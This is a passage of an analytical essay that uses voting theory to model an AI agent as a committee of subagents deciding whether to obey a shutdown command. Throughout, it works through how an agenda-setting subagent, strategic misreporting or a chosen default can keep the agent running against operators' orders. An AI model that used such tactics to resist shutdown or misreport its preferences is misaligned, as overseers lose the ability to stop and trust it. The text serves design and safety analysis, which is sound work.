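The *top cycle* is the smallest set of options that all beat every option outside the set. If voters vote sincerely, an amendment agenda can produce any option in the top cycle and no others. In this committee, the top cycle contains all four options. A setter who wants the agent to keep running can start with STOP against SAVE, then add FINISH, then CONTINUE. Each added option wins its vote, so the agent continues even though every subagent would rather it stopped.

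Subagents that look ahead avoid this. They see that FINISH would lose to CONTINUE in the last vote, so they treat a vote for FINISH as a vote for CONTINUE and choose SAVE. No amendment agenda that includes all four options can lead them to choose CONTINUE, because STOP *covers* it. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. STOP beats CONTINUE and also beats FINISH, the only option CONTINUE beats. The *uncovered set* contains the options that no other option covers, and Nicholas Miller proved in 1980 that strategic voting under the amendment procedure always selects an option from this set.

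Some uncovered options are still out of reach. *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control* (Banks, 1985) identifies the exact set of possible results. A chain starts with any option, and each option added must beat all those already in the chain. The chain is complete when no option beats everything in it. The possible results of strategic voting are exactly the last options in complete chains, now called the *Banks set*. In the four-option committee, FINISH followed by STOP is a complete chain, so some agenda leads to STOP. No complete chain ends in CONTINUE, because STOP could always extend it. One of Banks's examples has nine options, six of them uncovered, but strategic voting can lead to only five of those six.

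Banks also proved that if there is no Condorcet winner, foresight can narrow the setter's choice but always leaves at least three possible results. It therefore gives no protection when exactly three options form a circle. If any subagent may add options before voting starts, and all of them plan ahead, Miller and colleagues show that the result still lies in the Banks set but can depend on who proposes what first. *Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) reaches the same set from a definition of equilibrium that does not depend on how members make proposals.

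Under the *successive procedure*, the committee considers options one at a time and stops at the first one it accepts. A sincere subagent accepts an option if it prefers that option to all the remaining ones. This procedure gives a setter power even when there is no cycle. Suppose the verification subagent in the original example instead ranks CONTINUE > FINISH > STOP. FINISH is then the Condorcet winner and wins in every order under the amendment procedure. Under the successive procedure, a setter can defeat FINISH by putting it first. Only the task subagent prefers FINISH to both alternatives, so the committee rejects it and then chooses CONTINUE over STOP.

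This example fits a general result. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) notes that if some amendment agenda makes an option win, some successive agenda does too. Finding the right agenda is also easy, because the number of steps in the method from *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) grows only with the number of voters times the square of the number of options. Real committees also use other kinds of agenda, and *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* shows that allowing all the common kinds increases the agenda setter's influence, even over strategic voters.

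### McKelvey's theorem

Responses to a shutdown command can also vary by degree, such as in how long the agent keeps running and how much computing power it uses. The options are then points in a space. In the simplest model, each subagent has an *ideal point* and prefers the option closer to that point when comparing two.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that in two or more dimensions, if every point loses a majority vote to some other point, a single majority cycle covers the whole space. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get from any point to any other through a series of proposals, each of which beats the one before. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that this does not require voters to prefer points nearer to their ideal. Such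 a series connects virtually any two points as long as each voter's preferences are continuous and no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The series can end at a point that every voter considers worse than some available alternative.

The exception is a symmetry condition that Charles Plott described in 1967. With an odd number of voters who all have different ideal points, a point is unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other ideal points pair off in opposite directions from it. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended the condition to a continuous spread of voters and called it extremely restrictive. For three subagents, the condition requires their ideal points to lie on one line. The middle subagent's ideal point is then unbeaten, but if it moves slightly off the line, the cycle covers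 the whole plane.

Here is how a setter could use this. Let the first coordinate be how long the agent keeps running after the operators' deadline, in hours, and the second how much computing power it spends on checking the command, compared with its normal level. The deference subagent's ideal point is (0, 0), the task subagent's is (1, 0) and the verification subagent's is (0.5, 0.87). These form a triangle with equal sides, and the current plan is its centre, (0.5, 0.29). The setter makes three proposals:

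| Plan | In favour | Distance from deference | Distance from task | Distance from verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.29) | Starting plan | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| (0.5, −0.29) | Deference, task | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| (1.5, 0.29) | Task, verification | 1.53 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| (−0.5, 1.44) | Deference, verification | 1.53 | 2.08 | 1.15 |

The setter places each new plan just short of the last one's mirror image across the line joining two subagents' ideal points. The mirror image is exactly as far from those two points as the old plan, so the new plan is slightly nearer to both. Those two subagents approve it, and the third is left worse off. After three votes, the agent plans to stop half an hour before the deadline while spending far more on checks than even the verification subagent wants. The plan is now at least twice as far from each subagent's ideal point as the original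 was. All three would vote to go back, but the setter doesn't have to offer them that vote.

McKelvey's agenda setter needs to know every voter's preferences, and the voters must support proposals that are only slightly better for them. Feld and colleagues note that real setters have less information and that real voters may ignore tiny gains. But in an artificial agent, a module that can read the others' code or weights might have better information about their preferences than a committee chair has about the members', and a program can easily act on tiny gains.

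Memory would let the committee stop this setter. Miller and colleagues describe a committee that votes sincerely but accepts a proposal only if it beats every plan the committee has adopted so far. After the first step in the table, such a committee would refuse (1.5, 0.29), because deference and verification prefer the starting plan. The same rule would limit a money pump on the three-option committee to a single fee. Miller and colleagues prove that sincere voting with memory gives the same result as strategic voting with the agenda reversed. Memory therefore has the same limits as foresight, and the result still depends on the committee's first plan. An agent that starts with CONTINUE ends with FINISH, one that starts with FINISH ends with STOP, and one that starts with STOP ends with CONTINUE.

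### How far each vote can move the result

McKelvey's theorem does not limit how many votes the setter may need. Feld and colleagues derive such limits from the *yolk*, which they use to measure how far a committee is from having an unbeaten point. A *median line* has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If an unbeaten point exists, all median lines pass through it and the yolk has radius zero.

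Let the yolk have radius $r$, and let the current plan be at distance $d$ from its centre. A proposal can win only if it lies between the current plan and the plan's mirror image in the median line at right angles to the move. That line passes within $r$ of the centre, so mirroring moves the centre by at most $2r$. The plan's mirror image is at distance $d$ from the mirrored centre and therefore at most $d+2r$ from the real one. After $k$ votes on successive proposals, the result is at most

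$$d + 2kr$$

from the centre. If the setter must announce the whole agenda beforehand and the voters are strategic, the limit is $d+4r$, however long the agenda.

In the worked case, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle. Its radius is 0.29 and its centre is the starting plan, so $d=0$. The three proposals lie 0.58, 1.00 and 1.53 from the centre, close to the limits of 0.58, 1.15 and 1.73 for one, two and three votes. If the setter had to announce its agenda to subagents that look ahead, it could get no further than 1.15 from the centre, which would rule out the last plan.

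The limits apply only to outward moves. Feld and colleagues show that a setter needs at most two votes to reach any point nearer the centre than the current plan, even with strategic voters. To move outwards, the setter must make proposals that jump back and forth across the space in ever larger steps, as in the table. A rule against large changes makes this much harder. In their example, the yolk has radius 1 and no proposal may differ from the current plan by more than 6. A single vote can then move the result outwards by at most 0.58, instead of 2, from a distance of 10 from the centre, and by at most 0.2 from a distance of 30.

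Small committees tend to have large yolks. With three subagents, each side of the triangle formed by their ideal points is a median line, because it passes through two of the points and leaves the third on one side. The yolk must touch all three sides, so it fills much of the triangle. *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and colleagues, 1987) identifies the equilateral triangle as the case where the yolk is largest relative to the triangle's area. The uncovered set is then the entire triangle. With three voters, the uncovered set is also the same as the Banks set, so foresight alone rules out nothing inside the triangle.

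With more voters, median lines usually pass closer to the middle. Miller and Godfrey (2008), in *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games*, computed yolks for 335 sets of ideal points drawn at random from a square. Yolk size varied widely in small committees and began to shrink above about seven voters. With several hundred voters, the average radius was about a quarter of the average for committees of 3 to 15.

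This may be a reason to add subagents, but only if the new ones differ from the old ones. A committee of nine with three copies each of the deference, task and verification subagents has the same median lines as the original three, and therefore the same yolk.

### Setters who choose proposals as they go

An announced agenda protects strategic voters only if the setter has to stick to it. Ali and colleagues study a setter who makes one proposal per round after seeing how the last vote went. The winner of each round becomes the default for the next, and the agent carries out whatever survives the final round. All voters look ahead, and the setter cannot commit to its later proposals.

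Suppose the default in the four-option committee is STOP, and the setter ranks CONTINUE > FINISH > SAVE > STOP and has three rounds. It proposes SAVE, then FINISH, then CONTINUE, and every proposal passes. In the last round, the setter proposes its favourite among the options that beat the default, which is SAVE if the default is still STOP, FINISH if it is SAVE, and CONTINUE if it is FINISH. Working back from the last round shows that accepting SAVE in the first round leads to CONTINUE, while rejecting it leads to FINISH. Subagents 1 and 3 prefer CONTINUE to FINISH, so they vote for SAVE.

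The agent therefore keeps running, even though its default was to stop, every voter preferred stopping to continuing, and every voter looked ahead. The voters could not keep STOP because a majority would have accepted SAVE in the last round. With a fixed agenda, the best outcome this setter could have obtained was FINISH.

This result depends on whether the choice is *manipulable*, meaning that for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. Ali and colleagues prove that if the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of options, the setter gets its favourite from every default if and only if the choice is manipulable. The result assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options. It also holds for the successive procedure, so restricting the setter to one of these procedures does not help.

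The original three-option committee is manipulable for any setter that shares the ranking of one of its three subagents. Suppose the default is CONTINUE and the setter shares the deference subagent's ranking. The setter proposes FINISH and then STOP. The verification subagent ranks FINISH last but votes for it in the first round, because accepting it leads to STOP, while rejecting it would only postpone it to the second round. With the same two rounds, a setter that shares the task subagent's ranking gets FINISH, and one that shares the verification subagent's ranking gets CONTINUE. But a setter that ranks CONTINUE > FINISH > STOP cannot move this committee away from a default of FINISH, because the only option that beats FINISH is STOP, which the setter ranks last.

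How many rounds the setter has also affects the result:

| Rounds | Four options, default STOP, setter wants CONTINUE | Three options, default CONTINUE, setter wants STOP |
|---|---|---|
| One | SAVE | FINISH |
| Two | FINISH | STOP |
| Three | CONTINUE | STOP |
| No fixed end | SAVE | CONTINUE |

Without a deadline, the process stops only when a proposal fails or the setter proposes the current default. In the three-option case, a majority then refuses to move from CONTINUE to FINISH because it knows the setter would then move from FINISH to STOP. With a deadline, the setter can make a last proposal that it cannot change later. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter does best with several rounds and a known deadline. A shutdown command that gives the agent a fixed time to respond could therefore strengthen whichever subagent makes the proposals.

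When the options are points in a space, the setter's power depends on the number of dimensions. In one dimension, the setter cannot improve on a point between its ideal point and the median voter's. In two dimensions, the choice is not manipulable if the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. A setter that wanted (−0.5, 1.44) in the worked case might therefore fail against subagents that look ahead. In three or more dimensions, choices are manipulable except in rare cases, such as when four ideal points happen to lie in one plane. A setter can therefore gain by adding a third issue, even if it already has what it wants on that issue.

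These findings are compatible with the limits from the yolk, because each round moves the result by only one majority-approved step, which can end at most $2r$ further from the centre than it began. A small yolk slows the setter down but doesn't stop it if there are enough rounds.

A setter has even more power when subagents can trade resources. Ali and colleagues show that if a proposal can also redistribute something all the subagents want, such as computing time, the setter can manipulate the choice under every voting rule that gives no voter a veto. With three subagents and majority rule, three rounds are enough for the setter to strip each voter of its share, one per round, with the support of the other two.

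Their model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, Evdokimov (2024) studies a setter who keeps proposing until something passes, while voters hold private information. If the voters' information is equally precise, a patient setter can do as well as one who has that information. If one voter is much better informed, the setter's power depends on how far the voters' preferences differ. Evdokimov finds that requiring more votes for a proposal can help the setter, so a designer cannot assume that a higher threshold protects the committee.

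### Choosing what "not stopping" means

Even a single yes-or-no vote allows agenda control, because someone has to decide what happens if the committee votes no. Suppose the original three subagents vote on whether to stop now. If a no means FINISH, a slow wind-down, the deference and verification subagents outvote the task subagent and the agent stops. If a no means CONTINUE, the task and verification subagents outvote the deference subagent and the agent carries on. Every subagent's preferences are the same in both cases, but the verification subagent votes differently because it prefers carrying on to stopping, and stopping to a slow wind-down.

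Majority rule has the properties described in May's theorem in both votes, since each has only two options. Whoever reduced the three options to two holds the power. A module that summarises the situation for the others could do this without formal authority over the agenda, by describing the alternative to stopping as "finish the task" or as "carry on".

If the setter can make only one proposal against a default, it can do no better than its favourite among the options that beat the default:

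| Default | Only proposal that can pass |
|---|---|
| CONTINUE | FINISH |
| FINISH | STOP |
| STOP | CONTINUE |

With these rankings, STOP is the only default from which a single proposal can keep the agent running indefinitely, though a designer might expect it to be the default most likely to make the agent stop. It works as a safeguard only if no subagent that prefers continuing can make a proposal. If the deference subagent alone decides what reaches a vote, it can stop the agent by proposing nothing.

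### Choosing which premises come to a vote

A committee can accept every reason for stopping and still refuse to stop, as in the earlier example of a genuine command and a task that is safe to interrupt. An agenda setter can exploit this. Suppose the agent should comply if and only if the command is genuine and applies now rather than after the current job. The deference subagent believes both premises, the task subagent believes only the first, and the verification subagent believes only the second. A setter who wants the agent to stop can call binding votes on the premises, which both pass, while one who wants it to keep running can call a direct vote on complying, which fails because only the deference subagent believes both premises.

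Splitting the question in this way can turn a refusal into compliance, but never the reverse, as long as the subagents vote according to their beliefs. A subagent that wants to comply accepts both premises, so if a majority would comply, each premise also has a majority. A faction that wants to keep running can use the same method to win an exception to the command. Suppose the agent may continue if the task is urgent and nobody else can do it. If the subagents' beliefs are split in the same way, separate votes grant the exception even though two of the three think it does not apply.

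The more premises the setter adds, the less support it needs. Suppose the setter adds a third premise, that the agent can stop safely, and each of three subagents rejects a different premise. Every premise then passes by two to one, so the agent complies, although all three subagents believe it should not.

The subagents can defend themselves by misreporting their beliefs. In the case with two premises, the task subagent expects the premise votes to lead to a shutdown that it considers mistaken. It can vote that the command is forged, although it believes the command is genuine. The first premise then fails by two to one, and the agent keeps running.

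## When a subagent gains by misreporting its preferences

One subagent can change the result by reporting a false ranking, even when there is no cycle and no agenda to exploit. Suppose the agent has a fourth option, HAND OVER, which passes its task to a successor. The committee uses the Borda count, which gives an option 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and none for a last. The verification subagent has checked the shutdown command and found it genuine, so it now agrees with the deference subagent. Both rank STOP > FINISH > CONTINUE > HAND OVER, while the task subagent ranks FINISH > STOP > CONTINUE > HAND OVER.

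| | STOP | FINISH | CONTINUE | HAND OVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Verification | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Task, true ranking | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with the true ranking | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Task, false ranking | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total with the false ranking | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

If all the subagents report honestly, STOP wins by 8 points to 7. If the task subagent instead reports FINISH > CONTINUE > HAND OVER > STOP, FINISH wins by 7 to 6. The task subagent can therefore defeat STOP on its own, even though STOP is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of the other two subagents.

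The task subagent's lie works only if HAND OVER is an option, even though every subagent ranks it last. With only the other three options, scored 2, 1 and 0, the best the task subagent can achieve is a tie between STOP and FINISH at 4 points each. Someone can therefore make a lie succeed by adding an option that every subagent ranks last.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that nearly all voting rules have this weakness. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved it independently. Let $f$ be a rule that picks exactly one winner from the reported rankings, and let $R_{-i}$ stand for the reports of everyone except subagent $i$. The rule is *strategy-proof* if no subagent can ever get a result it prefers by replacing its true ranking $R_i$ with a false one, $R'_i$. In symbols, there is no case in which

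$$f(R'_i, R_{-i})\; P_i\; f(R_i, R_{-i})$$

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the theorem as follows. If there are three or more options and the subagents may have any rankings, then at least one of these is true:

- The rule is dictatorial: the same subagent's first choice always wins.
- The rule is imposing: some option never wins, whatever the subagents report.
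- The rule is manipulable: in some profile, a subagent gains by misreporting.

A majority vote between STOP and CONTINUE avoids the theorem because a subagent can never gain by voting for the option it likes less. Median voting avoids it by restricting the rankings subagents may have, and drawing a ballot at random avoids it by leaving the result to chance. Banning one option from winning does not help if three others can still win. Returning several joint winners does not help either, because the agent can only do one thing, and any fixed way of choosing among the joint winners makes the procedure a single-winner rule again.

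Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't help either, because Gibbard's proof also covers procedures in which voters submit something other than a ranking. In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 10, CONTINUE beat FINISH by one point. If the task subagent had given CONTINUE 0 instead of 6, FINISH would have won.

### Why the proof resembles Arrow's

In *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, Reny (2001) proves both results in parallel columns, with the same five steps. The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem uses *monotonicity* where the proof of Arrow's theorem uses independence of irrelevant alternatives. Monotonicity means that a winning option keeps winning when subagents change their rankings, as long as none of them moves another option from below the winner to above it.

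Strategy-proofness implies monotonicity. Suppose STOP wins, then one subagent changes its reported ranking without moving any option from below STOP to above it, and FINISH wins instead. If the old ranking put FINISH above STOP, a subagent whose true ranking is the old one would gain by reporting the new one. If the old ranking put STOP above FINISH, the new one does too, so a subagent whose true ranking is the new one would gain by reporting the old one. In both cases the rule is not strategy-proof.

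If every option can win in some profile, monotonicity also guarantees that an option wins whenever all subagents rank it first. Suppose three subagents all rank STOP first and CONTINUE last, so STOP wins. CONTINUE then rises to the top of one ranking after another. Once all three subagents rank it first, CONTINUE must win, and monotonicity allows the result to change only when CONTINUE overtakes STOP in someone's ranking. Suppose the result changes when this happens in subagent 2's ranking. Rows 1 and 2 show the profiles just before and just after.

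| Row | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CONTINUE > STOP > FINISH | STOP > CONTINUE > FINISH | STOP > FINISH > CONTINUE | STOP |
| 2 | CONTINUE > STOP > FINISH | CONTINUE > STOP > FINISH | STOP > FINISH > CONTINUE | CONTINUE |
| 3 | CONTINUE > FINISH > STOP | CONTINUE > STOP > FINISH | FINISH > STOP > CONTINUE | CONTINUE |
| 4 | CONTINUE > FINISH > STOP | STOP > CONTINUE > FINISH | FINISH > STOP > CONTINUE | STOP |
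| 5 | FINISH > CONTINUE > STOP | STOP > FINISH > CONTINUE | FINISH > CONTINUE > STOP | STOP |

CONTINUE still wins in row 3, because no subagent has moved another option above it since row 2. Row 4 differs from row 3 only in that subagent 2 has swapped STOP and CONTINUE, so one of those two must win. If CONTINUE won, monotonicity would make it win in row 1 too, but it doesn't. So STOP wins in row 4.

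To get from row 4 to row 5, subagents 1 and 2 first reorder FINISH and CONTINUE in their rankings, leaving STOP where it was. Subagent 3 then swaps STOP and CONTINUE. Again, either STOP or CONTINUE must win. It must be STOP, because everyone ranks FINISH above CONTINUE, and if CONTINUE won here, it would still win after everyone moved FINISH to first place.

In row 5, STOP wins although subagents 1 and 3 both rank it last. By monotonicity, STOP wins whenever subagent 2 ranks it first, so subagent 2 is a dictator for STOP. The same argument shows that every other option also has a dictator. These must all be the same subagent, because two dictators could rank different options first, and both options would have to win. As in Arrow's proof, a third option extends one subagent's power over a single pair to power over all the options.

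Gibbard's original proof used Arrow's theorem directly. Nipkow's *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (2009) also derives the result from Arrow's theorem, in a form that a computer can check.

### How often lies pay and whom they harm

The theorem guarantees only that at least one profile contains a profitable lie. Conitzer and Walsh summarise later work that estimates how common such profiles are. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz studied rules for three or more options that differ from every non-manipulable rule in at least a share $\varepsilon$ of profiles. They proved that the probability that a random profile is manipulable is at least the inverse of some polynomial in the number of voters, the number of options and $1/\varepsilon$. Manipulable profiles can therefore become rarer as a committee grows, but not exponentially rare.

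As the electorate grows, a group of liars eventually has almost no chance of changing the result if its size grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, but can almost always change it if its size grows faster. This holds for a very large class of voting rules, under some assumptions about how votes vary. These results are about large electorates. In a committee of three, each subagent has a third of the votes, so the number of voters offers no such protection against lying.

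A successful lie does harm in some cases but not in others. Conitzer and Walsh mention voters who abandon a candidate with no chance and choose between the two front-runners, which may produce the same winner as an honest runoff. In the Borda example, the harm is that the agent finishes its task before it stops, which is the second choice of the two subagents that wanted it to stop at once.

The outcome can be worse if those two defend themselves. Suppose they expect the lie and both report STOP > CONTINUE > HAND OVER > FINISH, to push FINISH down. STOP and CONTINUE then tie at 6 points each, and FINISH gets 3. If ties go to the default and the default is CONTINUE, the agent ignores the command, although all three subagents prefer both stopping and finishing to carrying on. If only one of the two reports this ranking, the lie fails, because STOP wins with 6 points to 5 each for FINISH and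 CONTINUE. The two therefore need to coordinate their defence as well as anticipate the lie.

Misreporting also makes the ballots an unreliable record of the subagents' preferences. Conitzer and Walsh note that after a manipulated election nobody knows how popular the losing options were. An engineer who reads the ballots in the Borda example would wrongly conclude that the task subagent would rather hand over to a successor than stop, and might make the wrong repair as a result.

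A subagent can even create a majority cycle by misreporting its preferences. Suppose the verification subagent in the original three-option example truly ranks CONTINUE > FINISH > STOP, which makes FINISH the Condorcet winner. If it reports CONTINUE > STOP > FINISH instead, the cycle returns. If the committee defaults to CONTINUE whenever it finds a cycle, the verification subagent then gets its first choice instead of its second. A cycle in an agent's ballots therefore doesn't prove that the subagents' real preferences form a majority cycle.

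### What a subagent needs in order to misreport

The task subagent can deliberately misreport its preferences only if it keeps preferring FINISH from the vote until the result, has some idea of how the others will vote, and itself stands to gain if FINISH wins.

A module that ranks plans by a fixed formula has lasting preferences, but it always reports what the formula gives. It could misreport only if some part of it compared the likely results of different reports. The viewpoints that appear briefly in a language model's written reasoning may not have lasting preferences.

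A subagent that lies without knowing the other votes can end up worse off. Suppose the deference and verification subagents actually rank STOP > CONTINUE > FINISH > HAND OVER. The task subagent's lie then takes 2 points from STOP and gives 1 to CONTINUE, so the two tie at 6 points each. If CONTINUE wins the tie-break, the task subagent gets its third choice instead of its second.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a related experiment in which language models with full information about each other's preferences did not always gain by misreporting their own. The models reported their preferences over partners to a mechanism that then matched them. Under one common procedure, the Boston mechanism, models that misreported got partners they preferred. Under another, EADA, misreporting often left them worse off, even in cases where a well-chosen lie should have gotten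 them a better partner.

The most doubtful condition is that the subagent itself gains something. Ngo expects subagents to act strategically because one goal's biggest obstacle is often another goal. He therefore expects any goal that can learn from experience to develop ways to avoid or win such conflicts, as he thinks happens in human minds. This is why he rejects the usual proposal that a group of agents should maximise a weighted average of their utilities. The only way to find out those utilities is to ask the agents, who could lie. He prefers procedures under which each subagent does best by following the rules.

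One objection is that parts trained together on a single objective may have no separate interests. Gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, adjusts every part of a network to improve the score of the whole. Training therefore tends to remove a false report from the task subagent if it lowers that score, and strengthens it if it raises the score. When a false report raises the score, the other parts lose nothing that the score measures. It is also unclear what would make the report false, because a part that exists only to influence the whole may have no true ranking apart from the one it reports.

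In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo discusses a version of this objection, that gradient descent will update AIs without their consent. He answers that AIs may come to influence their own training by choosing or creating the data, by controlling how they explore or think during training, or by persuading the people in charge. A whole AI might do these things, but a subagent would first have to get the whole AI to do them on its behalf. To manage that, it would already have to win the internal conflict that the influence was supposed to help it win.

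The objection is strong for a single network trained on one objective, but it does not apply to a committee that an engineer assembles from separately trained modules. If a task module is rewarded for finished tasks, and its votes affect whether tasks get finished, training directly rewards it for misreporting its preferences when doing so helps get tasks finished. An engineer could test a module for this by keeping its evidence about the situation fixed and changing only the information it gets about the other ballots. A sincere module would report the same ranking each time.

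### Networks trained to manipulate

In *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) studied how much a subagent needs to know before it gains by lying. They trained nearly 40,000 small neural networks, and more than 100,000 by a later version of the study. Each network was one of 26 sizes and acted as one voter in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options, under one of eight voting rules.

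The researchers drew each voter's utility for each option in every election at random between 0 and 1. The network received its own utilities and one of six kinds of information about the whole electorate, such as how many voters ranked each option first, which option won each pairwise vote, the margins of those votes, or which options would win if everyone voted honestly. It then assigned a probability to every ranking it could submit, including the honest one. With six options, there were 720 rankings. During training, the researchers computed the best rankings for each election and rewarded the network for putting its probability on any of them.

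They then tested each network on new elections by submitting its most probable ranking. They measured success by *profitability*, the utility gained over honest voting divided by the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst options. A score of 1 would mean turning the worst result into the best. For comparison, they calculated what an ideal manipulator would gain with full information and unlimited computing power.

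Large enough networks learned to gain by misreporting preferences under all eight voting rules when they knew only which option won each pairwise vote. Also knowing the margins made little difference, except under the Borda count. Knowing only how many first-place votes each option received was far less useful. With six options, it was enough to manipulate plurality voting, where the option with the most first-place votes wins, but hardly any other rule.

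The Borda count and plurality voting were the easiest to exploit, and smaller networks could exploit the Borda count than could exploit a more resistant rule such as Stable Voting. The networks gained little under *instant runoff*, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, or under *minimax*, which picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. Instant runoff resisted them because the right lie was hard to find; an ideal manipulator gained more under it than under some of the other rules. Networks that knew only who would win an honest election could still manipulate instant runoff fairly well, but that information was of little use against minimax.

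The ideal manipulator gained more from lying when there were more options, but the networks captured a smaller share of that gain as the number of options rose from three to six. Under Stable Voting, a rule based on pairwise margins, a single voter could barely manipulate a committee of 11 but did better in a committee of 10, where pairwise votes can tie.

For a committee of subagents, the most important finding is that the networks needed little information to manipulate a vote. If an agent logs its pairwise tallies where the subagents can read them, a would-be manipulator has about as much information as it can use under most of these rules. However, Holliday and colleagues assumed that everyone else voted honestly, used committees of at least five voters rather than three, and trained the networks directly on the best lies. Their results show that a network can learn to manipulate a vote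 if rewarded for it, but not that the parts of an ordinary trained network would start doing so by themselves.

### What computational hardness protects

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a voting rule might be safe in practice if finding a profitable lie takes too much computation. They found that many rules do not make it that hard. Conitzer and Walsh describe a simple method for a single manipulator. The manipulator puts its favourite option first, then fills each remaining place with any option that can go there without beating the favourite.

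In the Borda example, the task subagent puts FINISH first, which gives FINISH 7 points. STOP would get 8 points in second place, so the subagent puts CONTINUE there. STOP would still tie with FINISH in third place, so the subagent puts HAND OVER third and STOP last, which completes the false ranking that won.

Other problems are *NP-hard*, meaning that for every known method that always solves them, the number of steps can grow faster than any power of the problem's size. Manipulating instant runoff is NP-hard even for one voter, and manipulating the Borda count is NP-hard for two voters who work together. But these results assume that the number of options can grow without limit. With four options there are only 24 rankings, so a subagent can try them all.

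Working out how to misreport can be computationally hard even with three options if voters have different weights. Under the veto rule, the option with the fewest last places wins. A coalition that wants STOP to win may have to divide its last places almost equally between FINISH and CONTINUE, and splitting a list of weights into two equal sums is NP-hard. This is a serious obstacle only when the coalition is large and the weights are big numbers, so it would not stop two or three subagents.

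NP-hardness also describes the worst cases, and typical ones can be easy. Conitzer and Walsh report that one algorithm often found manipulations of instant runoff quickly, even with hundreds of options. Two Borda manipulators can use a simple method that needs at most one more accomplice than the best possible plan. Manipulating Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates options with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard, but Holliday and colleagues' networks learned to do it.

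A subagent might not need to calculate which ballot would help it. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, built 600 small elections with five voters and three to five options. In half of them, a voter could get a better result by misreporting its preferences. In those elections, a random ballot beat an honest one 22 percent of the time. Random voting improved the result by only 0.05 places on average in the voter's own ranking, compared with 1.26 for the best ballot, because many random ballots made the result worse. But a subagent that met the same situation repeatedly, and whose rewards depended on the result, could keep the ballots that worked and drop the rest.

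## Voting rules that prevent cycles and what they do to shutdown

A designer can prevent majority cycles in an agent by restricting its subagents' preferences or by changing how the agent counts their votes. Either change also affects which subagents can stop the agent and which can keep it running.

### Options on a line

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles cannot occur if every voter's preferences are *single-peaked*. The options lie in order along a line, here from STOP through FINISH to CONTINUE. A subagent's ranking is single-peaked if, on each side of its first choice, it prefers the options closer to that choice. With three options, this means that the subagent does not rank the middle one last, as Conitzer points out.

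This works because, when an odd number of subagents are lined up by their first choices, the first choice of the middle subagent, called the *median* subagent, beats every other option. The median subagent and everyone to its left prefer that choice to any option further right, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to options further left and to any shorter list of the options, so no smaller group of options can form a cycle either.

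Median voting also gives subagents no reason to misreport their first choices. Suppose the subagents vote on how many more hours to run, and their first choices are 0, 2 and 10. The median is 2. If the agent took the average instead, it would run for 4 hours, and the subagent that wants 10 hours could get them by reporting 28. Under median voting, reporting 28 leaves the result at 2. A subagent can move the median only by reporting a number on the other side of it, which moves the result away from what the subagent wants.

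Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, asked which other rules have this property when voters report only their first choices. If the rule must also treat voters alike and never pick a result that all of them would agree to change, it has to be a form of median voting. The designer may add fixed ballots to those of the voters, as long as there are fewer fixed ballots than voters. With three subagents, the designer can add two:

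| Fixed ballots (hours) | All five ballots in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 24 | 0, 0, 2, 10, 24 | 2 hours |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 10 | 1 hour |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 10 | 0 hours |

With both fixed ballots at 0, the agent stops as soon as any subagent wants it to. This favours shutdown without giving any subagent a reason to lie. But if the subagents want the agent to run for 2, 5 and 10 hours, it still runs for 2 hours, whatever the operators ordered.

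The original committee does not meet Black's condition, because the verification subagent ranks FINISH, the middle option, last. Reordering the options doesn't help, since each of the three is some subagent's last choice. The verification subagent also no longer does best by reporting honestly. If all three subagents report their true first choices, the median is FINISH, but the verification subagent can change it to STOP, which it prefers, by claiming STOP as its first choice.

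Conitzer mentions a suggestion that designers choose the options so that single-peaked preferences become likely, and thinks such preferences are most plausible when the options are numbers, such as the size of a budget. Voting on hours would fit. However, the verification subagent objects that a slow wind-down is insecure, so it might prefer both 0 hours and 1,000 hours to 2. If the subagents also vote on computing power, the cycles in McKelvey's theorem can return.

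### Requiring more than a majority

A committee can also require more than a bare majority to replace one option with another. Suppose a change needs $q$ of $n$ votes. A cycle through $k$ options then needs $k$ winning groups, one for each step. No subagent can belong to all of these groups, because its own ranking would then be circular. Each group leaves out at most $n-q$ subagents, so $k$ groups can leave out everyone at least once only if $k(n-q)\ge n$. Cycles are therefore impossible with fewer than

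$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{n-q} \right\rceil$$

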